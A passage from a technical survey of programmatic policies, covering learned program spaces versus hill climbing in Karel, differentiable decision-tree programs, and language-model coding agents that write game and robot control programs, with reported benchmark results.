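The researchers first generated 50,000 random Karel programs, without reference to any task, and used 35,000 of them for training. One network, the encoder, converts a program into a list of numbers, and another, the decoder, converts the list back into a program. Training has three aims. The first is for the decoder to reproduce the program's text. The other two concern behavior, because differently written programs can do the same thing, such as `repeat(2): move()` and `move() move()`. The reproduced program should act like the original, which the researchers measure by the share of steps before their actions first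 differ. A third network, which receives only the list of numbers and the state of the grid, should also be able to predict the program's actions.

To solve a task, LEAPS then uses the *cross-entropy method*. It picks a random point, adds noise to generate a cluster around it, decodes each point in the cluster into a program, and runs the programs to measure the reward each earns. It averages the best points to get a new centre and repeats. The decoder is reusable, so a new task needs only this search.

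Trivedi and colleagues tested the parts of their method by having the system reproduce the behaviour of programs it had not seen, scored on a scale that goes up to 1.1. The full method averaged 0.84. Training on text alone lowered this to 0.67, and replacing the cross-entropy method with 64 random points gave 0.58. A network that learned from reward to write programs symbol by symbol, with no learned space, scored 0.56. It rarely wrote loops or conditions and produced long strings of actions instead, probably because a plain action is rewarded immediately, whereas a loop has to be completed first.

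The drawback is that the space mainly contains programs like those it was trained on. These had at most 44 symbols and averaged 18, which helps explain the poor result on Harvester.

### Plain search over the code

*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) tested whether the learned space helps the search by comparing it with hill climbing, one of the oldest search methods, which uses no training or neural network. Hill climbing starts with a random program and makes 250 variants, each by replacing a randomly chosen part of the program with a new part generated by the rules of the grammar. If a variant scores higher than the current program, the search continues from that variant. If none does, it starts again from a new random program.

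Each method could run up to a million programs. Hill climbing got a perfect average score on all six of the tasks that Trivedi and colleagues had introduced. On four harder tasks it did better than LEAPS every time:

| Task | LEAPS | Better search in the learned space | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
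| Snake | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The middle column shows results from an improved search that Carvalho and colleagues ran in the learned space. This search keeps several good candidates instead of averaging them. It closes most of the gap on OneStroke and all of it on Seeder, so LEAPS did poorly on those tasks largely because of its search procedure. On DoorKey and Snake, the learned space itself seems to be the problem.

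Carvalho and colleagues measured how long two neighbouring programs take the same actions and found the two spaces about equally good, so the similarity of neighbours does not seem to explain the result. With very little noise the learned space looked better, but often only because the "neighbour" decoded to the same program. When they ran hill climbing from 10,000 starting points in each space, the search in the learned space was more likely to get stuck at a *local maximum*, a program that is better than all its neighbours but still not good.

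On the DoorKey task, the searches in the learned space all got stuck at a reward of 0.5. The robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal in that room. The learned space contains programs that score higher, but the searches never reached them. Hill climbing also rarely finds such programs from any one start, but it reaches them by restarting many times. LEAPS trains its space so that nearby programs behave similarly, which doesn't guarantee a path of rising rewards. A program that picks up the marker and stops may behave almost exactly like one that goes on to the goal, and still have no neighbour that scores higher.

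Later work in the learned space has caught up on some tasks. *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) searches for several different programs that work well in sequence. It solves DoorKey completely but scores only 0.62 on OneStroke and 0.36 on Snake. As in *Program Machine Policy*, a neural network chooses which program runs next.

Direct search requires running huge numbers of programs, which is easy in a small grid world and hard on a real robot. Recent methods are designed to waste fewer runs. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) searches directly for programs that control game characters, and uses a large set of rules to skip redundant programs. In Karel, for example, such a rule could discard any program that turns left and immediately turns right again. *Learning Explainable Representations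 of Complex Game-playing Strategies* treats writing the program as a reinforcement learning task. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, applies one grammar rule at a time until the program is complete. On grid tasks, this method found programs competitive with those of a leading search method, using far fewer samples.

### Programs with soft branches

Hill climbing uses only one number from each program it runs and ignores everything that happened during the run. Gradient methods can learn from all of it, but they need something smooth to adjust. One solution is to make the program smooth during training and convert it to an ordinary program afterwards.

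*Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) used an early version of this approach to learn programs that classify behaviour rather than policies. The method fills the unfinished parts of a program with small neural networks and trains them. If the program still does badly with these flexible networks, it probably has no good completion, so the search can drop it.

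Qiu and Zhu's π-PRL (2022) makes the whole policy smooth. Hu and colleagues, who build on it, use a language of nested if-then-else statements, like the racing one. The soft version blurs a program in two ways. At each point where the program could either end in an action or branch again, it keeps both possibilities and gives each a probability. And a condition no longer chooses one side outright. If its weighted sum comes to x, the "then" side gets the share 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In the CartPole example from the start, where the sum was −0.45, the hard rule always pushes left, while the soft rule pushes right 39% of the time. The chance of each action is a weighted average over all the paths through the tree:

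π(a | s) = Σ P(ζ) π_ζ(a | s),

where P(ζ) is the probability of path ζ and π_ζ is what that path contributes in situation s. Everything in this formula changes smoothly, so gradient training can adjust the structure and the constants together.

But the soft tree is a blend of many programs, and a person who wants to read the policy needs a single one. π-PRL gets it by keeping the most probable option at each point and deleting the rest. If a short program has a probability of 55% and a longer one 45%, the longer one disappears, with all the constants that training had fitted for it, even if the policy owed its success to the two together. Hu and colleagues show that the change in expected reward is

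E[ m × (Q_keep − Q_del) ] / (1 − γ),

where m is the total probability of the deleted paths, and Q_keep and Q_del are the average values of the paths that stay and the paths that go. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the loss by 100, so deleting even 1% of the probability can be costly if the deleted paths were much better.

Their own method, DiPRL, keeps m small by making the tree commit during training. It measures indecision by the *entropy* of the path probabilities,

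H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when one path has all the probability and 0.69 when two paths have half each. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty α(H − H̄), where H̄ is a small target value. Since m can never exceed H, a low entropy guarantees that rounding deletes little. The strength of the penalty, α, is delicate. If it is too weak, useful behaviour stays spread over several branches and rounding still destroys it. If it is too strong, the tree settles on a poor program before it has explored better ones. No fixed value worked reliably on all tasks, so DiPRL adjusts α automatically, leaving the structure open early on and pressing harder later.

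Hu and colleagues measured the reward before and after rounding. The table gives averages over three runs, and higher is better:

| Task | π-PRL, soft | π-PRL, rounded | π-PRL, rounded and retrained | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher2D (an arm pushes an object) | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle (a runner clears hurdles) | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze (a four-legged walker in a maze) | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

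On Pusher2D, retraining recovers the lost score. On the other two tasks it recovers less than half of the loss, because the remaining structure is too simple to express a good policy. Comparing scores just before and just after rounding makes this kind of failure easy to detect, but it is easy to miss if you look only at the training curve of the soft policy, which is not the version that would be deployed. In the maze, DiPRL's program scores well below the soft π-PRL policy, so committing to a single program can lower the score even when rounding goes smoothly. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only three runs per task and results differed widely between runs.

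The guarantee also covers only one of the two kinds of blurring. The entropy penalty pushes the structure toward a single program, but Hu and colleagues' formula leaves the conditions soft, and the final program replaces them with hard ones. A condition whose sum is often close to zero, like the −0.45 above, could behave quite differently after that change.

DiPRL needs no oracle, so it has no distillation gap, but its language has only if-then-else. Hu and colleagues warn that DiPRL may settle on a readable but not very good program when a task needs loops. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the approach is hard to extend because languages with loops and internal memory tend to have so many abrupt jumps in behaviour that gradients are of little use, and finding programs in them still requires a search through discrete changes to the code.

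## Having a language model write a program that then runs alone

Hill climbing changes programs blindly, so most of the changes it tries are useless. A language model can propose a change for a reason, such as moving the paddle earlier because the ball keeps getting past it. It can also write ordinary Python, which allows so many possible programs that blind search would rarely find one that works.

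The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The model reads a description of the task, the observations and the possible actions, and writes a first policy.
2. A computer runs the policy and records its score, often with a log of events, images or video.
3. The model reads these records next to the code and writes a revised version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out. The researchers then freeze the version with the best score.

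Many revisions make a program worse, so it is important to keep the best version, not just the last one. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a model revise programs for six Atari games. In 72% of the episodes, the program scored below the best one found earlier in the same run, often because the model had replaced a rule that worked. None of the programs crashed or chose an illegal action.

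A program that runs alone also acts much faster than a language model. In the same experiments, a language model that chose every action itself took 1.29 seconds per action, while the finished programs took about 11 millionths of a second.

### Breeding many programs

The loop can work on a population of programs or on a single one. The population version goes back to FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for problems in mathematics and computer science. The user supplies a function that scores solutions and a program with one function left to improve, much like a sketch. Programs that run correctly go into a database divided into "islands" that develop separately. To make a new program, FunSearch picks two from one island, favouring short ones with high scores. It shows them to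 the language model in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and asks for the next version. From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. The researchers drew about a million samples from a fast model this way.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch improved a function that gives every point a priority. The fixed part of the program then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions this produced a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Because the result was a program, the researchers could also study how it worked. They noticed that a point's priority depended on whether its coordinates matched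 when read from opposite ends, and they used this to construct the set by hand.

*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* applies the same idea to control. Its method, MLES, keeps a pool of 16 Python policies, each with a short note on the idea behind it. Some requests ask the model for a new strategy. Others show it pictures of how a policy behaved, and ask it to repair the logic or adjust the important numbers. The researchers compared MLES with PPO, which had the same number of episodes to learn from, and with EoH, an evolutionary method that gets scores but no pictures:

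| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, new situations | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| EoH | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

On Lunar Lander, a score above 1 means a successful landing in every situation, and on Car Racing, 100 means the car completed every track. The pictures made a large difference on Car Racing. The lower scores in new situations are unsurprising because the policies trained on only five landings and four tracks.

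These results also depended on MLES starting from a simple working policy. Without one, the same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.67 on Lunar Lander, while the newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01.

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that feedback matters. With about 45 calls to the model per run, prompts in the style of FunSearch led to an average reward of 9 on Lunar Lander. Adding episode statistics, typical failures and hints about the task raised this to 67, though some of the gain may come from the hints rather than the feedback. A longer run produced a 59-line program that landed successfully 70% of the time, against 60% for PPO, but its average reward was lower, at 144 against 214. The difference in success rate is only one landing if the rates come from ten episodes, as the scores during the search did.

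### One agent and one code base: Breakout

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng gave the whole job to one coding agent, Codex, which kept editing the same code. Weng first asked it for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. Weng could not tell from a low score whether the program had misread the screen, confused the actions or followed a bad plan. So Weng asked the agent to maintain a complete experiment, with tests of what each action does, a log of every trial and videos of the failures.

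In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing two walls gives the maximum score of 864. The agent first located the ball and paddle by their colours, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for those that tracked their positions. The program could use the ball's position and speed to calculate where it would come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls. An early version scored 99, and a later one scored 387.

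At a score of 387, the paddle was returning the ball reliably, but the ball was repeating a path that hit no more bricks. The agent discovered this by looking at the video and the last few dozen steps. Someone who saw only the score might have tried to make the paddle more accurate. The agent instead added a rule that, after 1,024 steps without a reward, aims the paddle slightly away from the landing point so that the ball bounces off differently. This raised the score to 507.

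The next fault involved fast balls that had already dropped to the paddle's level. The program aimed at where the ball would be six steps later, which took the paddle too far. The agent shortened the prediction to three steps for fast balls, and the score rose to 839.

Now the first new rule was causing trouble. When only a few bricks remained, the deliberate offset pulled the paddle away from balls it needed to hit. The agent made the offset shrink as the ball approached. Simplified, the aiming code now looked like this:

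```
offset = 0
if steps_since_reward >= 1024:
    offset = next_in_cycle(+12, -12, +6, -6)
if score >= 432:                      # first wall cleared
    offset = offset * min(1, steps_to_paddle / 8)
target = landing_point + offset
```

If the full offset is 12 pixels, the program uses all 12 when the ball is eight or more steps away, 6 when it is four steps away, and none on contact. The agent also added a 2-pixel correction for the delay between a command and the paddle's movement. The program then scored 864 in each of three episodes.

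Weng published commands that reproduce the scores of 387, 507 and 839 by running the program with the later rules switched off, so anyone can check what each rule contributes. Each score comes from a single episode with the same random seed, though, so the gains between them may differ in other episodes.

The agent later replaced the memory readings with colour detection on the screen image, and this version also reached 864. It needed only 14,504 steps of play, but the agent had already worked out the rest of the program.

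### Walking robots and a memorised route

Weng gave Codex a harder control problem in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. Codex's initial gait, in which each joint follows a rhythmic wave, averaged 2,291 points. Steering corrections and more complicated waves raised the average to 3,162. A broad search over the gait's numerical settings did not reliably improve on that, so Codex changed the method. At every step, the new program tests dozens of small random corrections to the gait in a physics simulator, looking several steps ahead, and makes the first movement of the best sequence. The final version averaged 6,006 over five episodes. A similar program for the half-cheetah averaged 11,837. Weng places both scores in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results.

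These programs are harder to predict than the Breakout program. A reader can understand the gait and the planning procedure but still has to run the simulator to find out the next movement. The programs also need a good physics model while they run, which is easier to provide for a simulated robot than for a real one.

To test the approach more widely, Weng then ran the agent without supervision on 57 Atari games, in 342 runs. On a scale where 1 is the human baseline, the programs that used the screen image reached a median of 0.81 after 9.7 million steps. Two versions of PPO reached 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million steps. Results differed greatly between games. For example, PPO was much stronger in Atlantis and Road Runner.

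Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and enemies, exposed a different weakness. The player has to do many things in the right order before earning any points, so the score gives little guidance. One run reached 400 points, but its program was essentially a list of 86 fixed moves, each a short series of button presses. It played them back from one particular starting state, using almost no information from the screen.

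This program is about as transparent as a policy can be, since a reader can see every move in advance. But it is a recording of one successful route and cannot recover if an enemy turns up in a different place. Weng concludes that games like this need programs that can store intermediate states, search from them and return to a plan after a mistake.

### Letting an optimizer set the numbers

Several of the improvements in Breakout came mainly from a well-chosen number. Ahmed and colleagues let the language model choose such numbers in games with a few simple actions, but not when a program has to control motors.

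Their Pong program shows how well the model can do by itself. One version moved the paddle toward the ball's current height, stayed still when it was within 8 pixels, and scored −8. After seeing a record of the paddle arriving late, the model wrote a version that works like this:

```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if paddle.y < target - 4:
    return DOWN
if paddle.y > target + 4:
    return UP
return STAY
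```

Heights count downward from the top of the screen, and `ball.dy` is the distance the ball moves down per step. Suppose the ball is at 100 and moving down by 4 per step, and the paddle is at 110. The old program moves the paddle up toward 100. The new one expects the ball at 120 and moves down. This version scored +18 out of a possible 21. (The comments in the original code are less dependable than the code itself. One says that the paddle holds the centre when there is no ball, but the program just leaves it wherever it is.)

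For walking robots, the model writes a list of 14 quantities that might be useful, such as the forward speed, the sum of the joint angles in the back leg, or a wave that rises and falls with time. The program then computes its action as

a = clip(W φ(o, t)),

where φ(o, t) is the list of quantities for observation o at time t, rescaled to similar sizes. W is a table of weights with one row per motor, and "clip" keeps the result within the range that the motors allow. The half-cheetah has six motors, so W contains 6 × 14 = 84 numbers. A random search sets them by nudging all the weights in various directions, running the robot, and shifting the weights toward the changes that earned more reward. The researchers repeat this for several lists and keep the best result. The model never sees the weights or learns how well its list did.

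The half-cheetah program scored 3,959, about a third of what Weng's program scored, but unlike Weng's, it needs no simulator while it runs. Its largest weights are mostly on quantities that describe the robot's current state, with smaller weights on the time-based waves, so the robot mainly reacts to its own movement rather than following a fixed rhythm. A reader can learn this from the weights, but predicting a single motor command still requires adding up 14 products.

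A good score can also be misleading. The simulated humanoid earned 473 points without walking, because the task rewards every time step in which the robot stays up. It ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point.

Separating a program's structure from its numbers also helps when conditions change. Ahmed and colleagues altered the physics of the game Flappy Bird after the model had finished writing its programs. The frozen program failed in five cases, and adjusting only its numbers fully restored it in three. When gravity was reversed, no choice of numbers was enough, because the program's structure would have to change.

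*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) reports a similar transfer in fluid dynamics. One of its programs uses small jets to calm the waves on a thin film of liquid. The program measures the shape of a wave upstream and waits 11 steps before responding, roughly the time the wave takes to arrive. When the researchers moved the program from five jets to ten, the coding agent kept its structure and changed only a few numbers, including the delay, which fell to 8 steps.

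With the same amount of simulation, the agents' best programs beat the best neural policy on eight of 13 flow-control tasks and matched it on two. Garnier and colleagues also prohibited programs from looking ahead in a copy of the simulator, which Weng's Ant program does. This makes their comparison closer to one between two kinds of policy with the same information.

### What the model contributes, and what the search does

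A language model can write a program that plays games better than the model itself does. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) tested this on 16 one-player text games, including 2048 and Blackjack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fairly cheap model, averaged a reward of 0.673 when it chose the moves itself. The Python programs it wrote averaged 0.870, slightly more than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, which averaged 0.844. GPT-5.2 still did better than the programs in five games, worse in three and the same in eight. Running GPT-5.2 on the games with and without reasoning cost about $640 in total, while running the finished programs cost almost nothing.

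AutoHarness arranges its programs in a tree, where each revision branches off from an earlier version. It chooses the next version to revise at random but favours promising ones, so a weak early program may still be revised. A program that makes an illegal move gets a value of 0, and any other gets 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is its reward between 0 and 1. The search took 89 revisions per game on average. Lou and colleagues did not try to write complete policies for two-player games, because such games often require looking ahead at an opponent's possible replies.

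In a small language, a coding agent can lose to plain exhaustive search. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* compares the two on 14 games, with 20 minutes per game and one shared language. The exhaustive search ran on a laptop and tested every program up to a certain size, apart from those that its rules excluded as redundant or unhelpful. The table gives average scores relative to that search:

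| Method | Score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | about 2 million |
| Agent and search combined | 1.23 | about 171,000 |

In one game, a mouse has to press a button to make pieces of cheese appear and then collect them. Exhaustive search found a program that circles the button until there is cheese all over the map before collecting any. The agent missed this strategy. When the researchers showed it such solutions and asked why it had missed them, it usually answered that it had framed the task too narrowly and explored too little. That may be true, but an explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what went wrong.

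In the combined method, the agent writes a program with a gap, and the exhaustive search fills the gap. This lets the agent set up larger structures than the search would reach in 20 minutes, while the search finds details that the agent would miss.

The language suits exhaustive search unusually well. Its only number is 2.5, so the agent could not make the kind of adjustment that helped so much in Pong and Breakout. Python has far too many possible programs to test them all.

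PPO, trained on 100 million frames per game, beat all three methods on average, but mostly because of two games. The combined method did better than PPO in ten games and worse in three. In one of those two games, PPO scored 157 against 24 by pressing a button faster than the shared language allows.

*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple alternative to elaborate evolutionary methods, which is to ask a language model for many independent programs and keep the best. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on eight of nine mathematical problems. It matched AlphaEvolve, a more powerful relative of FunSearch, on two.

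The fuller study, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), gives a lower count. With $20 per problem, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second simple method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization tasks.

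How people set up the problem mattered more. On one of the mathematical problems, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482.

None of these tests involved a control policy. Running a policy produces a long record of behaviour that the model can learn from, but independent sampling does not use that record. The gain from adding pictures in MLES suggests that such feedback helps more in control than in these mathematical problems. But MLES did not compare its method with random sampling, so it is unclear how much its pool of programs contributes.

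Gideoni and colleagues also point out a risk in freezing the program with the best score. When scores are noisy, a search that tries many programs tends to pick one that scored well by luck. They saw this with programs that organise several calls to a language model to solve competition mathematics. The selected programs lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new problems, while simple majority voting lost about 5. They recommend retesting the top candidates with more repetitions before choosing one.

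### Frozen programs on real robots

On a real robot, every attempt takes time, and someone often has to put the objects back. In *ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for a robot with two arms and three cameras. The model could try its code on the robot, build simulations, and ask a person to guide the arms through a task. People could reset the scene at most ten times per task during development, not counting resets for demonstrations. The team then froze each program and ran it 30 times.

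The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials over eight tasks, or 92.1%. The robot inserted a charger into a socket in all 30 trials and packed a pair of shoes into a box in 27. Packing bags of bread was the hardest task, with 25 successes. Average times ranged from about one minute to just over two. The language model took no part in these trials, but the programs still used perception software to locate objects.

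Before settling on this method, the team developed the charger program in six different ways:

| Help available during development | Successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 18 |
| Written advice and videos of human hands on request | 22 |
| Written advice and robot demonstrations on request | 26 |
| Written advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 16 |
| Robot demonstrations at the start, then ten rounds in simulation | 0 |
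| Written advice, robot demonstrations and simulation, all on request | 30 |

The program that the model refined in simulation failed to grasp the plug, so it never reached the socket. The simulated camera images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulation did not reproduce the real depth camera's blind regions at close range. Over ten rounds, the model fitted its grasping code to images and distances that the real cameras could not reliably supply. The program went straight from the simulator to the final trials, so this problem could not show up earlier.

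Simulation was useful when the model could check the results on the robot. The model could then use it for limited questions, such as whether a path avoids an obstacle. Compared with the same help without simulation, this raised successes from 26 to 30 and cut development time from 3.7 to 2.6 hours. The team developed only one program under each condition, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The drop to zero is much harder to explain by chance, and the failure at the grasp fits the simulation's known faults.

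As with the detector that takes a vase for a cup, an engineer might not have found this problem by reading the code.

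## Agents that write code as they act and keep skill libraries

The charger program that never grasped its plug could not recover because nothing was revising its code by the time it ran. An agent that keeps using the model as it acts can detect that its gripper is empty and write different code. However, this makes the agent slower, and an inspector can no longer read the whole policy before it starts.

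### From single calls to snippets

SayCan (2022) is an early example of a robot whose language model picks skills from a menu. It scores descriptions of ready-made skills, weights each score by an estimate of whether the skill could succeed at that moment, and runs the best one. In their survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li and colleagues contrast this with *Code as Policies* (2022), where the model writes short pieces of Python, or snippets, that combine perception, geometry and movement. A snippet for "put the block nearest the bowl into the bowl" could look like this:

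```
bowl = get_position("bowl")
blocks = find_all("block")
nearest = min(blocks, key=lambda b: distance(b, bowl))
pick_up(nearest)
place_in(bowl)
```

With fixed tool calls, the model would look up the bowl's position, then the blocks, and compare the distances itself before naming a block to pick up. If it got the comparison wrong, the record would show only an odd choice of block. In the snippet, the computer does the comparison, and the third line shows the rule for choosing. Someone can also edit the snippet after the task is over or run it again on another table.

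*CodeAct* (2024) applied the same idea to software agents, which work with files and online services instead of blocks. Fu and colleagues cite it as evidence that executable code is a better form of action than the alternatives.

### What CaP-X measured

CaP-X, presented by Fu and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested such agents on robots. It gave 12 language models seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, re-stacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, and using two arms to lift an object together or hand one over. Each task had 100 trials per setting, and the settings differed in how much help the models got.

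The easiest setting combined true object positions from the simulator with large functions, so a single call such as `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")` returned a place to grip. Fu and colleagues then removed help in three steps, and average success fell at each one. They first replaced the true positions with perception from camera images, then broke the large functions into small ones, and finally deleted the usage examples from the documentation.

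With the small functions, the model has to write the code that the large ones contained. To pick up the cube, its program must mark the cube's pixels, combine them with a depth image, get possible grips from a network, convert the chosen grip from the camera's coordinates to the room's, and solve for the arm's seven joint angles. Part of the fall comes from programs that crashed, and the rest comes from programs that ran but still failed.

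When models had to write one program without feedback, none matched the 88.5% success of human-written code. The humans could debug their programs, and they needed a few hours for lifting or stacking a cube and two to three weeks each for inserting the peg and the handover.

Fu and colleagues next let the models continue after a failed attempt. A model could read its program's printed output and any error messages, then write more code for the current scene. Success rates rose for most models. Many added print statements to get information they needed, such as the estimated height of a cube.

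Agents did worse when they got a camera image after each attempt than when they got only text. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because training data rarely pairs code with pictures of its physical effects. Agents did best when a separate vision-language model looked at the images and described in words what had changed and whether the task looked complete. Newer models may not have this weakness, since the models tested all date from 2024 and 2025, and pictures did help in MLES.

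CaP-Agent0, which Fu and colleagues built from these lessons, works with the small functions. It also gets the verbal descriptions of changes and a library of nine helper functions. For each snippet, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 write three drafts each, and one model merges the nine drafts into the version that runs. The merged snippets tended to include a fallback before anything had failed, while a single model usually added one only after a failure.

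| Task | CaP-Agent0, successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100 |
| Stack cubes | 98 |
| Lift a cube | 97 |
| Re-stack cubes | 89 |
| Lift with two arms | 74 |
| Hand over between arms | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0 |

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written code on four of the seven tasks. Its average of 68% is still well below the 88.5% for human-written code, mostly because of the last two rows. The agent sometimes failed because it took unfinished tasks for finished ones. Fu and colleagues tried instructing it to accept only explicit evidence of completion, but the average fell slightly, to 65%.

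Revision also takes time. In a test with Gemini 3 Pro, stacking cubes took 20 seconds per trial with a single program and nearly two minutes with repeated attempts and descriptions of the scene.

### Reading a snippet before it runs

Some failures are visible in the code before the arm moves. When Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to stack a red cube on a green one, its program amounted to this:

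```
green = get_object_pose("green cube")
red = get_object_pose("red cube")
target = green + [0, 0, 0.05]     # 5 cm higher
goto_pose(target)
open_gripper()
```

The gripper never closes on the red cube, so it is empty when it moves above the green cube and opens. Anyone who knows what these functions do can reject the snippet immediately.

Fu and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that worked in simulation. Afterwards its programs fetched the red cube first and calculated the stacking height from the sizes of both cubes instead of assuming 5 cm. On a real arm, successful stacks rose from 3 to 19 out of 25 trials, compared with 21 for human-written code. The improvement is easy to see in the snippets, but the training changed the model's weights, which nobody can read in the same way.

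Other failures are not visible in the code. After a failed grasp, one of CaP-Agent0's programs checked whether the robot was holding the cube by running SAM3, the network that marks pixels, with the prompt "red cube" again and estimating the height of the marked object. If the height was above 15 cm, the program reported success. Otherwise it opened the gripper, moved the arm out of the way and tried again. The logic is sound, but the check relies on the same network as the grasp. If SAM3 marks the wrong object both times, the program can report success when the robot has picked up the wrong object.

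In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this criticism more broadly, arguing that the programs in CaP-X use the output of their perception functions without checking it, so errors build up along the program. For instance, if each of ten steps works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time. The lift check shows that the agents do verify some results, though not with independent evidence.

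### Low scores on altered household tasks

Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs on LIBERO-PRO, which takes familiar tasks and either swaps the objects' positions or changes the instruction to concern a different object. Each figure below is a success rate in percent, averaged over ten tasks with 50 trials each.

| Task group and change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
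| Object, positions swapped | 0 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Object, instruction changed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Goal, positions swapped | 0 | 0 | 38 | 26 |
| Goal, instruction changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Spatial, positions swapped | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Spatial, instruction changed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

All of these scores are low. CaP-Agent0's clearest advantage is that it can respond to a new instruction, which the VLAs almost never did. Its failures often came from the perception and motion planning that its programs relied on. SAM3 often marked the can of tomato sauce when prompted for the alphabet soup, and the arm knocked over neighbouring objects because its motion planning did not account for them.

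Li and colleagues report an audit that corrected several of the benchmark's faults, after which one baseline's score on the spatial tasks with changed instructions rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. Some of the zeros in the table may therefore be due more to the benchmark than to the policies.

### How a skill library works

CaP-Agent0 writes new code for every trial. Gao and colleagues point out that whatever it gains by retrying is lost when the trial ends, so the agent has to repeat the work in the next trial. A skill library keeps some of these gains.

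Its best-known early example is Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager's library works in six steps:

1. *Write.* The language model writes a JavaScript program for a task in the game.
2. *Test.* The program runs, and a second use of the model, the critic, judges from the state of the game whether the task succeeded.
3. *Store.* If the critic approves, the code goes into the library.
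4. *Describe.* The library files the code under a description in words.
5. *Retrieve.* For a new task, the agent searches the descriptions and puts the closest matches into the model's prompt.
6. *Reuse.* The model writes a new program that can call the stored ones.

Li and colleagues report that Voyager discovered 73% fewer distinct items without the critic, which checks whether the agent has succeeded. This result shows the value of that check, not of the skill library. Better evidence for the library is that it allowed another agent to solve tasks that agent had failed without it.

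CaP-Agent0's nine helper functions came from a simpler process. Fu and colleagues pooled every successful program that the 12 models had written with the small functions, extracted the functions defined in them, and had Gemini 3 Pro identify those that recurred and weren't tied to a particular task. Most of the nine do geometry, such as turning marked pixels into points in the room. One chooses a grip by discarding every candidate that tilts more than about 37 degrees from straight down and returning the highest-scoring one left. These functions are short and contain no neural network, so an engineer can read them once and test them separately.

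### ASPIRE: storing repairs

The library in *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) holds mostly advice on fixing programs. In one task, a robot had to fetch a radio from a table. It found the radio but repeatedly failed to drive up to it. ASPIRE records every call to a perception, planning or control function, along with its inputs, its outputs, and images from just before and after. From this log, the agent could see that perception had worked and that the navigation calls were returning errors. The requested positions were within about 20 cm of the table's edge, where the collision checker would not let the robot go. The agent changed the program to try several directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio.

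The library entry for this repair describes the symptom (planning errors near an obstacle), the fix, and when to apply it. Entries can also include a sketch of the code. The library accepts an entry only after a new agent, working independently, has used it successfully on the original task.

Written advice can carry over to a robot that could not run the original code. Lu and colleagues gave three skills from a simulated one-armed robot to an agent programming a real two-armed one. The agent's successes at lifting a can rose from 13 to 19 out of 20, and it processed about a tenth as much text to get its first working program. When the task was opening and pushing a drawer, the agent succeeded 11 times out of 20 with the advice and found no working program without it.

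In another experiment, the agent wrote programs for ten long tasks it had not practiced, under both kinds of change. It succeeded about 5% of the time with an empty library and about 31% of the time with skills from 90 shorter tasks.

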